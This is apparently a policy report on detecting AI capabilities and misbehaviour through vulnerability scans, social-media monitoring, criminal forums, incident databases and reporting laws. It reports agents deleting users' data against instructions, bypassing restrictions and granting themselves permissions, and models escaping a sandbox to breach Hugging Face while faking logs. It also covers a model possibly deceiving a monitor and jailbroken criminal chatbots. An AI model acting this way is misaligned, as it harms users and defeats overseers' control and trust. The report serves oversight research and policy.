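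The first Mythos scan of curl reported five vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed one, of low severity, classed another as an ordinary bug, and found the other three to be false alarms. Epoch AI counts four false alarms, apparently including the bug. Stenberg concluded in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing".

He had good reason to be unimpressed, but the result is weak evidence about Mythos in general. Other AI tools had already led to 200–300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easiest flaws were gone. A month after the scan, the number of confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting the next release rose from thirteen on 5 June to eighteen on 12 June. Unless all five additions were in new code, the scan had missed some of the flaws that remained.

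The scan could not test exploit writing, the skill in which Epoch AI saw the clearest improvement. Maintainers usually need only a reproducer, not a complete attack, so a model could become much better at writing exploits without any change in the number or accuracy of bug reports. AISI's simulated attacks are more informative about whether AI can break into a computer system, even though they have no active defenders.

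Published totals of vulnerabilities are even harder to interpret than reports. it-daily's *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026) gives an average of about 500 vulnerabilities fixed in each 6.x version of the kernel. The number per version passed 1,000 with 7.0, reached 1,500 with 7.2 and was close to 2,000 by September 2026. According to Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026), most of these vulnerabilities were low priority, often in old or obscure code.

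Almost any bug might matter for security, so the kernel team says it is "overly cautious" and gives CVE numbers to bug fixes even when nobody has shown that an attacker could use the bug. It also publishes the numbers in bursts, including 432 in about 31 hours in July 2026, according to a message quoted in Haxby (2026). AI did not find all of those flaws in that time, so the date a report arrived is a better guide to when the ability appeared than the date its CVE number was published.

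## Searching social media and criminal forums for evidence

Most people who post about an AI model online are not writing to anyone who could check their claims, so someone has to search for the posts. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the best-documented search, the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from AISI. Shaffer Shane and colleagues built the prototype to look for scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of its users or developers.

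The Observatory also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, in which a model acts against its user's wishes or conceals something, but not necessarily both. An agent that openly deletes files after its user told it not to would qualify. The Observatory calls every such event an incident even if it harmed nobody, so "case" is clearer here.

### From three million posts to 698 cases

The researchers searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain either a word that suggests scheming or an expression of shock, and include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. They used more than 1,000 search terms, ranging from "exfiltrate" and "without permission" to "yikes". They required images or links because they wanted transcripts, not just people's descriptions of what a model had done.

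A cheap, fast language model then screened the posts. It was instructed to keep anything borderline, because a false alarm at this stage would only lead to a second check. It still removed 94.6% of the posts.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and their images and scored each post from 0 to 9. A claim without evidence could score at most 2. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot that looked more like scheming-related behaviour than an ordinary mistake, although the behaviour could be minor and the evidence incomplete. A score of 7 required evidence that would concern a sceptical expert. The researchers instructed Opus to choose the lower score when in doubt, and to reject jokes, advertisements, ordinary factual errors and behaviour that the user had deliberately provoked. They kept posts that scored 5 or more.

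The last step removed duplicates. Software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups if they involved the same product doing the same kind of thing within 60 days and their texts were at least loosely similar. A further review covered every group of three or more posts. The study describes this review as manual, but its software list gives Opus 4.6 as the tool used.

| Step | What remained | Share of the previous step |
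|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 3,391,950 posts | |
| Screening by the cheap model | 183,420 posts | 5.4% |
| Scoring by Opus 4.6 | 895 posts | 0.5% |
| Removal of duplicates | 698 cases | |

Removing duplicates made a big difference, because 112 of the 895 posts were about a single event, in which an agent deleted a user's emails. The method still counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five cases, although one was a later report of the same deleted database, another was a follow-up about the same erased code, and a third was a round-up of several companies' agents. The database deletion also appears to be one that Fortune reported in July 2025, before the study period began. A few errors like these barely affect a total of 698, but old stories that resurface could distort the count for a quiet month.

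Of the 698 cases, 516 scored 5, the minimum to qualify, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182. Only one case, the attack on the matplotlib maintainer, scored 8, and none scored 9.

### Testing the scoring model

To see whether Opus's scores were reasonable, two experts scored 52 posts with the same rubric. The researchers then compared nine language models with the experts' consensus, which was usually the average of their two scores. They measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

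κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement is weighted by the square of the gap between the two scores, so a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two experts' scores had a kappa of 0.70. Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.77 with the experts' consensus, the highest of the nine models. It was also the most consistent when it scored the same post again.

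Opus did roughly as well as a third expert would have, which is impressive for a model that can read 183,000 posts. It seems to have done better than a human because it was compared with the average of two people's scores. An average is easier to match than one person's scores, since some of the individual errors cancel out. If two experts agree at 0.70, a third who is just as good should agree with their average at about 0.76.

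Kappa is also a poor measure of errors at the threshold. If the experts give a post 4 and Opus gives it 5, the disagreement hardly affects kappa, but it adds a case to the count. Three-quarters of the cases scored exactly 5, so such errors could change the count substantially.

The bigger problem is that the researchers chose the 52 posts by hand to include examples of each behaviour as well as irrelevant posts. In the real stream, credible posts are very rare. Opus gave only 0.5% of the flagged posts a score of 5 or more, so its false alarm rate cannot be much higher than that. About 90 of the 895 accepted posts would be false if that rate were 0.05%, and more than 700 if it were 0.4%. A test on 52 posts cannot distinguish these two rates, since a perfect result would be likely with either.

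Experts could answer the question with little work by checking a random sample of the posts. If they checked 100 of the 895 and found 80 credible, the confirmation rate for all 895 would be between about 71% and 87%, with 95% confidence. The researchers read individual cases and looked into the background of some, but concentrated on those with high scores or behaviour of special interest. Estimating how many good posts the pipeline missed would take a much larger sample, drawn from the posts the two models rejected.

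### Why the number of cases rose

The number of cases rose much faster than the number of related posts from the first 32 days of the study to the last 32.

| | First period | Last period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with AI and a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Posts flagged by the cheap model | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Cases | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

The rise is too large to be due to chance, and growing interest in AI misbehaviour probably explains only part of it. Models may have become more inclined to scheme, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use of agents or changes in what people report could also explain the rise.

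Wider use of agents is a very plausible explanation. Several agent products came out during the study, including OpenClaw in November 2025. An agent that deletes a database leaves a log, which is better evidence than the text of a chatbot's lie and would probably get a higher score. If people switched from chatbots to agents, a larger share of flagged posts would score 5 or more, even if neither kind of product behaved worse than before.

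The number of cases is roughly a product of three quantities:

Cases = agent sessions × share of sessions with misbehaviour × share of those that someone posts with good evidence

If the number of sessions tripled and the share that people posted rose by 60%, there would be 4.8 times as many cases without any change in the models' propensities. If sessions, the share posted and the models' propensities all rose by 70%, there would be 4.9 times as many. The Observatory cannot tell these explanations apart because it does not know the number of sessions. Developers know this number for their own products. An outsider could get part of the answer by following a single model version. If cases keep increasing while the model stays the same, the cause is probably how people use it or report on it.

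Publicity may have contributed too. The deleted emails and the matplotlib attack both attracted attention in the last month of the study. Removing duplicates filters out copies of a famous story, but not posts by users who read it and decided to write about their own agents.

The Observatory's later figures make a steady rise in propensity less convincing. It recorded 158 cases in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The daily average fell from a peak of 10.5 cases in March to 5.3 in June, then rose to 11.3 in the 30 days to 7 August. People probably didn't use agents half as much in June as in March, and the models probably didn't become much better behaved and then much worse. Changes in reporting seem more likely to explain at least some of the swing. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had broken out of a hacking test could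 have encouraged people to post, and daily counts would show whether the rise began before then.

According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the Observatory rated a growing proportion of cases as more severe, although most had done no significant harm. An increase in posting alone is less likely to explain a rising proportion of severe cases than a rising number of them. But if people gave agents more access to their files and accounts during the year, the same misbehaviour would have had worse results.

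News about the figures can also end up in other collections. The OECD, an international economic organisation, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents, and its *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* lists press coverage of the July total as a separate incident. An analyst who combined the two collections would count the same events twice.

### Fakes, crops and confessions

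Screenshots are easy to fake. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in their browser and take a screenshot. A user can also tell a chatbot to write a sinister confession, then crop out the request so that the chatbot's real output looks unprompted.

The Observatory's main protection against fakes is its scoring prompt, which instructs Opus to reject the kinds of posts most likely to contain them and to judge whether the evidence is plausible. This probably catches jokes and clumsy forgeries, but it would not catch a forgery made carefully enough to look plausible. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that some fakes may remain. They could not verify one screenshot, which appeared to show Claude trying to deceive a second model whose job is to summarise Claude's reasoning for the user, but they listed it as possible evidence of a new behaviour. The screenshot is a reasonable basis for a laboratory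 test, but it is too weak to support a finding about Claude.

Links to the original conversation avoid most of these problems. If the agent runs on the user's computer, a checker could ask for the full log and a record of the files before and after it ran. The researchers suggest contacting the person who posted. This would be impractical for 183,420 posts but manageable for the 30 cases that scored 7 or 8.

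Even a genuine transcript can mislead. In several cases, the agent "admitted" to deception when the user confronted it. Language models often agree with an accusation because the user seems to expect it, so the admission is weak evidence of why the agent acted, and the agent's actions are better evidence. If it said it had saved a file and the file does not exist, the report was false, however the agent later explains it.

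The most harmful cases often had the least clear causes. Agents deleted databases and caused an outage, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that misunderstood instructions could explain these events just as well as hidden goals could.

### Who posts, and where

The Observatory searched only X, where technology professionals and AI enthusiasts are over-represented, and software developers posted most of its 2026 cases. A search like this will miss much of what happens in hospitals, schools and government offices, as well as developers whose employers forbid them to share transcripts. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that the figures give only a partial picture.

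Programmers are overrepresented on X, and they are more likely than most people to recognise that a model has done something technically remarkable. This makes X more useful than a random sample of the public for finding evidence of hacking ability, but less useful for measuring how often ordinary users encounter a problem.

Other researchers have searched Reddit, a collection of discussion forums. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) gathered 5.7 million posts from 1,000 forums, covering January 2025 to June 2026, and filtered them down to 575,000 about harms from AI. It gathered more posts than the Observatory did, and about 10% passed its filter, compared with 0.03% that passed the Observatory's two models. The two projects looked for different things, since a complaint about harm need not involve scheming or include a transcript. Neither percentage estimates how often AI misbehaves. *Move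 Fast and Mend Things* treats its posts as "noisy traces" of harms and concerns, which is also a fair description of the Observatory's posts.

### Adapting the search to capabilities

The Observatory looks for propensities, but its cases sometimes also reveal capabilities. Some agents got around a restriction on deleting files or gave themselves extra permissions. These restrictions were mostly weak ones on the user's own machine, so bypassing them took far less skill than breaking into a well-defended system would.

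A search for dangerous capabilities would need different rules about what to exclude. The Observatory's prompt gives a score of 0 to most behaviour that a user deliberately provoked, and caps most laboratory results at 5. These rules make sense for finding spontaneous misbehaviour, but a search for capabilities should put a post at the top of the list if it shows that someone tricked a model into writing a working attack on a bank, because the model can evidently write one.

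The search terms would also have to change, because people who get a model to do something remarkable often sound pleased, rather than angry or alarmed like people who discover that an agent has deceived them. A capability search would look for words such as "root access", "bug bounty" and "first try", for CVE numbers, and for links to code. Requiring a screenshot would exclude posts that link to a technical article instead, which is how Heelan's discovery of the Linux flaw might have been shared. Keywords would still miss some casual announcements, such as Alpöge's about the Jacobian conjecture, unless those announcements named an AI model.

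A capability search would also have to score posts differently from *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which uses a language model to label agent failures in Reddit posts. That paper instructs the model to judge the agent's behaviour even if the task succeeded, and to ignore crashes and other product bugs. In a capability search the result matters more than the behaviour, so the score would measure how hard the target was, whether the flaw was new, how much the user helped and whether a stranger could repeat the attack.

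Counting cases would matter much less in a capability search than it does for the Observatory, which needs hundreds of them to show a trend. A capability search might find one important post in a year, so it would make sense to accept many false alarms and have experts check the highest-ranked posts, running any attack code on an isolated machine. It would also be worth checking duplicates before deleting them, in case some came from people who had repeated the attack. The team would need to keep any successful attacks private until the software's makers had fixed the flaws.

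Such a search would be fairly easy to test in advance. Researchers could take discoveries that experts have confirmed, mix the original posts with millions of others from the same weeks, and count how many the system ranks near the top. WEB-RADR tested drug signals against known answers in a similar way. The test should also record how many false alarms experts would have to read before reaching each real discovery.

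### What criminals say about AI on their own forums

People who use AI to commit crimes have little reason to post about it on X, but criminals do discuss AI on forums where they trade malware (harmful software), stolen passwords and advice. Security researchers have been reading these discussions since soon after ChatGPT appeared.

The first reports came within weeks of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *OpwnAI: Cybercriminals Starting to Use ChatGPT* (January 2023), by the security firm Check Point, describes forum posts from the second half of December. One member shared a program that searched for files and sent them to another computer, and Check Point confirmed that it was a basic data stealer. Another shared a program for encrypting files, said it was the first he had ever written, and said that OpenAI's software had helped him. Both programs were simple enough that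 a competent programmer could have written them without AI, but the second post suggested that the model could help someone with very little skill.

A year later, Sophos X-Ops, the research team of a British security firm, found much less enthusiasm on the four well-known forums it examined for *Cybercriminals Can't Agree on GPTs* (2023). Two of the forums had fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period. Many members thought the models were overrated and unsuited to writing malware. Some worried that antivirus programs would detect the code, or that using the models would expose them. Less experienced members wanted AI to write malware for them, but often could not get past the model's refusals or understand the errors in what it produced. Sophos found only a few attempts at AI-written attack tools, mostly demonstrations.

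*Cybercriminals Still Not Fully on Board the AI Train (Yet)* (2025), a follow-up study of the forums, found that many members were still sceptical of AI. The main change was that some sellers had added AI features to existing tools, for example to write spam.

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre gives researchers access to a much larger collection, CrimeBB, which holds more than 100 million posts from underground forums. Researchers can use it to follow discussions over years. Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas used it in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) to study how criminals were adopting AI programming tools and agents. They found little sign that AI had transformed hacking. AI mostly helped people who could already program, and it was more useful in activities that criminals had already automated, such as running fake social media accounts.

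This scepticism has some value as evidence. Criminals would profit from a tool that broke into companies for them, and they have no reason to protect an AI developer's reputation. If thousands of them try the models and complain, the models probably do not make serious attacks easy for the average forum member. But the complaints only show what members could do with the prompts and accounts they had. Many ran into refusals, so they were partly testing the safeguards. A skilled team with a better set-up might have succeeded with the same model.

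Criminals' scepticism about the models of 2023 or 2025 also doesn't show what they can do with the models of late 2026. The posts in these studies come from before April 2026, when AISI measured a large advance in hacking ability with Mythos Preview. By then, software maintainers were already receiving accurate AI-assisted reports every day.

### Boasts and advertisements

Sellers on these forums exaggerate to make sales. In mid-2023 they began to advertise chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, supposedly built for crime and free of safeguards. Sophos found forum members accusing the sellers of several such products of fraud.

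Researchers learned much more from examining the products than from reading the advertisements. In *Malla: Demystifying Real-world Large Language Model Integrated Malicious Services* (2024), Zilong Lin and colleagues traced 212 malicious AI services to eight underlying models. In 2025 the security firm Cato Networks got two newer versions of WormGPT to reveal their hidden instructions, and concluded that one ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mistral AI's Mixtral. Both sellers had taken an existing model and instructed it to ignore its safeguards.

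An advertisement for a criminal chatbot is poor evidence of a new capability, because the underlying model is usually one that testers already know. It is better evidence that people can get around that model's safeguards, which the model's developer can check by buying access to the chatbot.

Buyers' complaints are probably more trustworthy than sellers' claims. Many criminal forums hold a buyer's payment until he confirms that the product works, and they have a section where members settle disputes. If a product keeps selling for months, that is some evidence that it works, but it doesn't show how dangerous the product is, because a tool for writing convincing spam could sell for as long as one for breaking into banks.

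### Whether the forums gave early warning

The December 2022 posts gave a modest early warning, three to four weeks after ChatGPT's release. They showed that beginners were using the model to write simple malicious programs before most companies had thought about the problem. None of these studies found a forum post that revealed a dangerous hacking capability before developers or official testers knew of it.

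Criminals with a valuable method lose by sharing it, because others would copy it and its targets would start to defend against it. Criminals are more likely to post a method once it is common enough that selling it earns more than using it, so a capability would tend to appear on criminal forums after it has spread.

Criminals can also sell a product openly on a forum without revealing that AI helped make it. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to develop ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, and had sold it on forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thought he could not have built the important parts himself. Any forum member could see the product, but could not tell from a list of its features who or what wrote the code. Anthropic could link the ransomware to Claude because it had a record of his sessions.

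Changes in the number of posts are also hard to interpret, because a drop in posts about AI attacks could mean either that criminals have lost interest or that they have moved somewhere more private. Several large forums banned ransomware advertisements in 2021, after an attack on an American fuel pipeline drew police attention, but the trade continued elsewhere. Police have since seized some forums, and members have moved to others or to private chat groups.

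## Incident databases and official reporting channels

Incident databases save analysts from searching for reports post by post. Some governments have also opened channels where developers, and in some cases ordinary users, can report what a model did. Most of these databases and channels exist to record harm, but a warning about a dangerous capability is most useful before anyone gets hurt.

A hypothetical report from a system administrator is a good test of incident databases and official reporting channels. A newly released model has broken into a copy of her firm's file server. She has the session log and the exploit code, and nobody has been harmed. To give early warning, a channel would have to accept her report and pass it to someone who can check it.

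### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone and covers near harms as well as harms, so the administrator could send in her report. But its entries come mainly from news stories and official announcements. In Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026), Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, explains that it has gaps because journalists cover only some incidents and people submit only some of those stories. By October 2025 the year's entries had passed the total for 2024, but Atherton attributes part of the rise to closer media attention.

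A story can take years to reach the database. On 16 September 2026, the database added an October 2022 news report about a Kansas police officer who had used licence-plate cameras to track his wife. It also added an entry on a knife attack on three children in Zürich in October 2024. The attacker had used ChatGPT in his planning, which outsiders probably could not have known until prosecutors described it in the indictment. The story of an Australian patient whose medical record contained a false claim written by an AI tool was added after only five weeks.

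Atherton (2026) lists 108 incidents the database added between November 2025 and January 2026, or about 36 a month. The largest group was scams that used deepfakes to impersonate well-known people. These scams have victims who complain and video clips journalists can show. When a model breaks into a test server, there is no victim or clip, and the press may treat this as an achievement, as it did with Heelan's discovery of the Linux flaw.

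Many entries also don't identify whose AI was involved, which is what a developer would most need to know. Booth reports that the AI developer was unknown in more than a third of the incidents since 2023. When a scam video spreads on Facebook, reporters name Facebook's owner, Meta, but not the tool that made the video.

The OECD's monitor is much larger because it is mostly automated. In May 2026 it listed about 15,346 incidents and hazards, according to the OECD, using articles from Event Registry, a news-tracking service. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. Software classifies each event as an incident or a hazard and writes the explanation.

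In March 2026, newspapers covered the Loss of Control Observatory's study of nearly 700 cases from X. The monitor grouped 15 articles about the study into one entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), and labelled it an incident. It thus recorded five months of separate events on many people's computers as a single event, dated by its press coverage. The software's explanation even cited risks to critical infrastructure and military applications as reasons to find that harm had occurred.

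The label also depended on how each journalist told the story. All 15 articles covered the same study, but the software classed one as a hazard because that article described no direct harm. Seven of the articles were in Greek, so the article count reflects which editors picked up the story more than how serious it was.

The monitor picks up news quickly, within a day or two in this case. But it would list the administrator's discovery only if a journalist wrote about it, and then probably as one hazard among thousands.

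### Channels for individual users

Direct reporting channels let users report problems without first having to interest a journalist. Dai and colleagues propose a way to organise such reports, called aggregated individual reporting, in which people affected by one AI system describe their experiences with it. An operator combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves, and certain findings lead to action. The operator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator.

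Dai and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that writes up medical appointments. Each doctor might notice an occasional mistake, but the combined reports could show that the tool tends to make mistakes when a patient has to take medicine on a schedule. The hospital could then warn its staff and inform the developer. The researchers knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

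They want to combine reports because one person's bad experience doesn't necessarily mean the system has a general problem. That is right for propensities and errors. But a scheme that waits for a pattern would hold back the administrator's report until other people reported similar experiences, even though one confirmed break-in is enough to show the capability. The scheme would need a second route for single reports with strong evidence.

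Flaw disclosure, which AI researchers have borrowed from software security, deals with reports one at a time. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors that includes a standard report form, rewards for people who find flaws, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and a coordination centre that would send each report to every company it affects.

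Legal protection matters because many AI companies' terms restrict outsiders from probing their models, as Stanford HAI explains. Someone who gets a model to write a working attack may have to admit to breaking those terms to report it. They could lose their account or face a lawsuit, so they may say nothing.

Some of the same researchers have since built a public reporting service. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Their forms had from seven fields, for OpenAI's security programme, to 53, for a system run by the US research organisation MITRE. Most forms asked for the model but not its version or the product the person had used it through, although developers need both to find the cause. Only two asked whether the reporter had already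 made the flaw public, which affects how soon attackers could copy it.

FLARE-AI accepts reports about any general-purpose AI system, whether or not anyone has suffered harm. Users first say whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. They also answer a question about child sexual abuse material, because FLARE-AI does not accept reports of it and directs people to the proper authorities. Users can finish after six required answers or fill in up to 30 fields. The administrator would answer no to the first question and yes to the second, and her report would be in scope.

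The form might be less suited to reporting dangerous capabilities that appear during permitted use. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as something that allows a violation of a safety or security policy. The administrator's case probably qualifies, because the model broke into a server when she had asked only for a diagnosis. But if a security firm had permission to attack its own server, the developer allowed such work, and the model did it very well, the firm might see nothing to report. The capability would be just as dangerous if a criminal used it.

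The service is also new. When it opened in July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, described it as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It keeps no central store of reports, which protects users and gives hackers less to steal, but recipients have to notice for themselves when several people report the same thing. The researchers have not yet measured whether the service leads to more reports or faster repairs.

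### Seven choices in the design of a reporting system

Governments have much more experience with incident reporting in other industries than in AI. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) examine nine of these industries in the United States, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and pesticides. They identify seven choices that designers of any such system have to make. The last column of the table below applies each choice to the administrator's report.

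| Choice | Options | What would suit the administrator's report |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning or accountability | Learning, because nobody has caused harm |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outside experts, employees, companies, governments | Users and outside experts, to a body that can run tests |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, because the model endangers other people's systems |
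| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Hazard |
| Legal force | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary for users, mandatory for a developer that confirms the report |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, because a checker will have questions |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, an audit or regulatory action | Testing, then sharing with other developers |

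In Wei and Heim's scheme, a hazard is a dangerous condition, such as a model's ability to attack servers. It becomes a situation when something in the outside world exposes it. They call these two stages "issues" and reserve "incident" for the near miss or harm that may follow. A system that accepts only incident reports could therefore miss a capability until someone had nearly used it to do damage.

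A reporting system's purpose affects most other choices about its design. Wei and Heim found that few systems combine learning with accountability, because people are less candid with an agency that can fine them. US aviation separates the two. Pilots and other staff send voluntary reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes identifying details. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use these reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975.

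The US rail regulator copied this model with NASA's help, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing, because the companies compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical details, and have almost no staff unions. Unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. Still, users can report without a company's permission, so a voluntary system for users would depend less on the companies, mainly for the logs needed to check a report.

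### What the law requires developers to report

China, the European Union, South Korea and California had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025, according to Wei and Heim. China's rules also require companies to give users a way to report problems. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's.

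| Rules | What developers report | Deadline | Would they have to report the administrator's discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Not as an incident, but it could affect their risk assessment |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
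| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Probably not |
| US federal steps of October 2026 | Incidents involving their models | Immediately, according to the White House | Unclear |

The EU's law defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The administrator's break-in caused none of these. But developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to keep gathering information about their models' capabilities after release. The methods suggested in the code include collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels, and watching public forums and social media. For finding serious incidents, the code suggests checking news and police reports, social media posts and incident databases.

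Of the four sets of rules, the EU's therefore come closest to making a developer look for the administrator's post. A developer that found and confirmed it would have to consider whether its earlier risk assessment still held. But signing the code is voluntary, and the code lists its methods only as examples, so a company could monitor its own logs and mostly ignore forums.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, grew partly out of the state's expert report on frontier AI. The report argued that even well-designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, so the state needs reports of what happens after a model's release. SB 53 repeats this reasoning in its opening findings. Lawmakers also wanted the state to be able to respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public.

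The duty to report is much narrower than that aim. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.
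- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Only the last of these, which concerns a model's propensity to deceive, can occur without harm. If a model learned to break into well-defended banks, the law would not require a report as long as nobody was hurt and the model didn't deceive its developer.

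Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents through a confidential portal, which the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The law requires the form to include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of the model. The administrator could fill in the description but would struggle to explain why her case qualifies. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, so it could legally leave hers unread.

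Few people would learn about the reports that did arrive. CalMatters (2025) explains that the public cannot obtain them through records requests, and that companies may have trade secrets removed before the reports reach lawmakers. From 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary, which would come too late to serve as a warning.

### The Hugging Face breach

The first big test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. An office spokesperson added that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

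KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the breach fell outside SB 53 because it had caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The first reason rules out three of the law's four categories of reportable incident. The second is debatable, because the law excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local's account of a METR investigation. The state could have asked whether this deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, though reasonable people might disagree about the answer.

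OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the same breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. But the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

Wei and Heim describe a similar gap in American data-breach laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. When states closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An exemption that sounds sensible can therefore hide serious events. Vague terms in a mandate can too, as when car manufacturers avoided reporting defects by disputing what counts as one.

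OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's law, but a deadline helps only once a company knows that something has happened. Anthropic disclosed that in July 2026 one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. It did not detect this until late September and told the police in early October. Even a 72-hour limit running from discovery would have left about two months between the tip and the report.

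Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the New York law does not equip the state to monitor risks from growing AI capabilities and gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to submit and setting strict standards for conflicts of interest, which would help when the company investigating an incident stands to lose from the result.

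In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to use a practice form, but the form had failed to load. The department processed none of the applications, and nobody was harmed. The White House's new task force on advanced AI then told developers to disclose incidents immediately and chose an official to design the disclosure process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

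Three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary practices for developers that train and test AI agents. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that defeat its operator's limits. An incident can count even if it doesn't affect outsiders. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The agencies set up channels for sharing information about both.

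This definition comes closer to the administrator's case than California's does. Her model broke through a server's security when she had asked only for help with a login problem. If the same thing happened in a developer's own tests, it could count as a control incident. It would not count if she had asked the model to attack the server, because the model would have been following instructions. A requested break-in could therefore fall outside the definition even if it showed far more skill than an unrequested one that qualifies. The practices are also for developers, so they give her no obvious place to send a report.

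### Near misses and open models

GovAI, an AI governance think tank, wants mandatory reporting to include near misses and to cover incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules about which data developers must preserve, and better ways to trace an agent's actions to its source. To encourage early and honest reports, it suggests trying safe harbours, which protect companies from some penalties for what they disclose.

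These changes would have covered the Hugging Face breach and would probably cover the visa applications. They would help less with a capability that someone discovers safely. The administrator's break-in might count as a near miss, because the model could have done the same on the real server. But a researcher who gets the same result on an isolated test machine has not come close to harming anyone. To cover such cases, regulators would need to add a separate trigger, such as credible evidence that a released model is better at hacking than its developer reported before release.

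Even that trigger would depend on somebody telling the developer, because the developer has no logs when people run open-weight models on their own machines. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover all the companies that supply, adapt or use a model. For instance, a cloud provider might notice an attack coming from its computers, or a firm that builds agents might receive complaints from customers.

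In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated a worrying capability outside any developer's own systems. They showed that publicly available AI models could power a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself from one machine to another, and that the worm could adapt its strategy as it spread. The public knows about this because academics publish their results. No law required anyone to report it. SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about less powerful models, and a laboratory demonstration would not be a critical safety incident anyway.

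### Cost, confidentiality and overload

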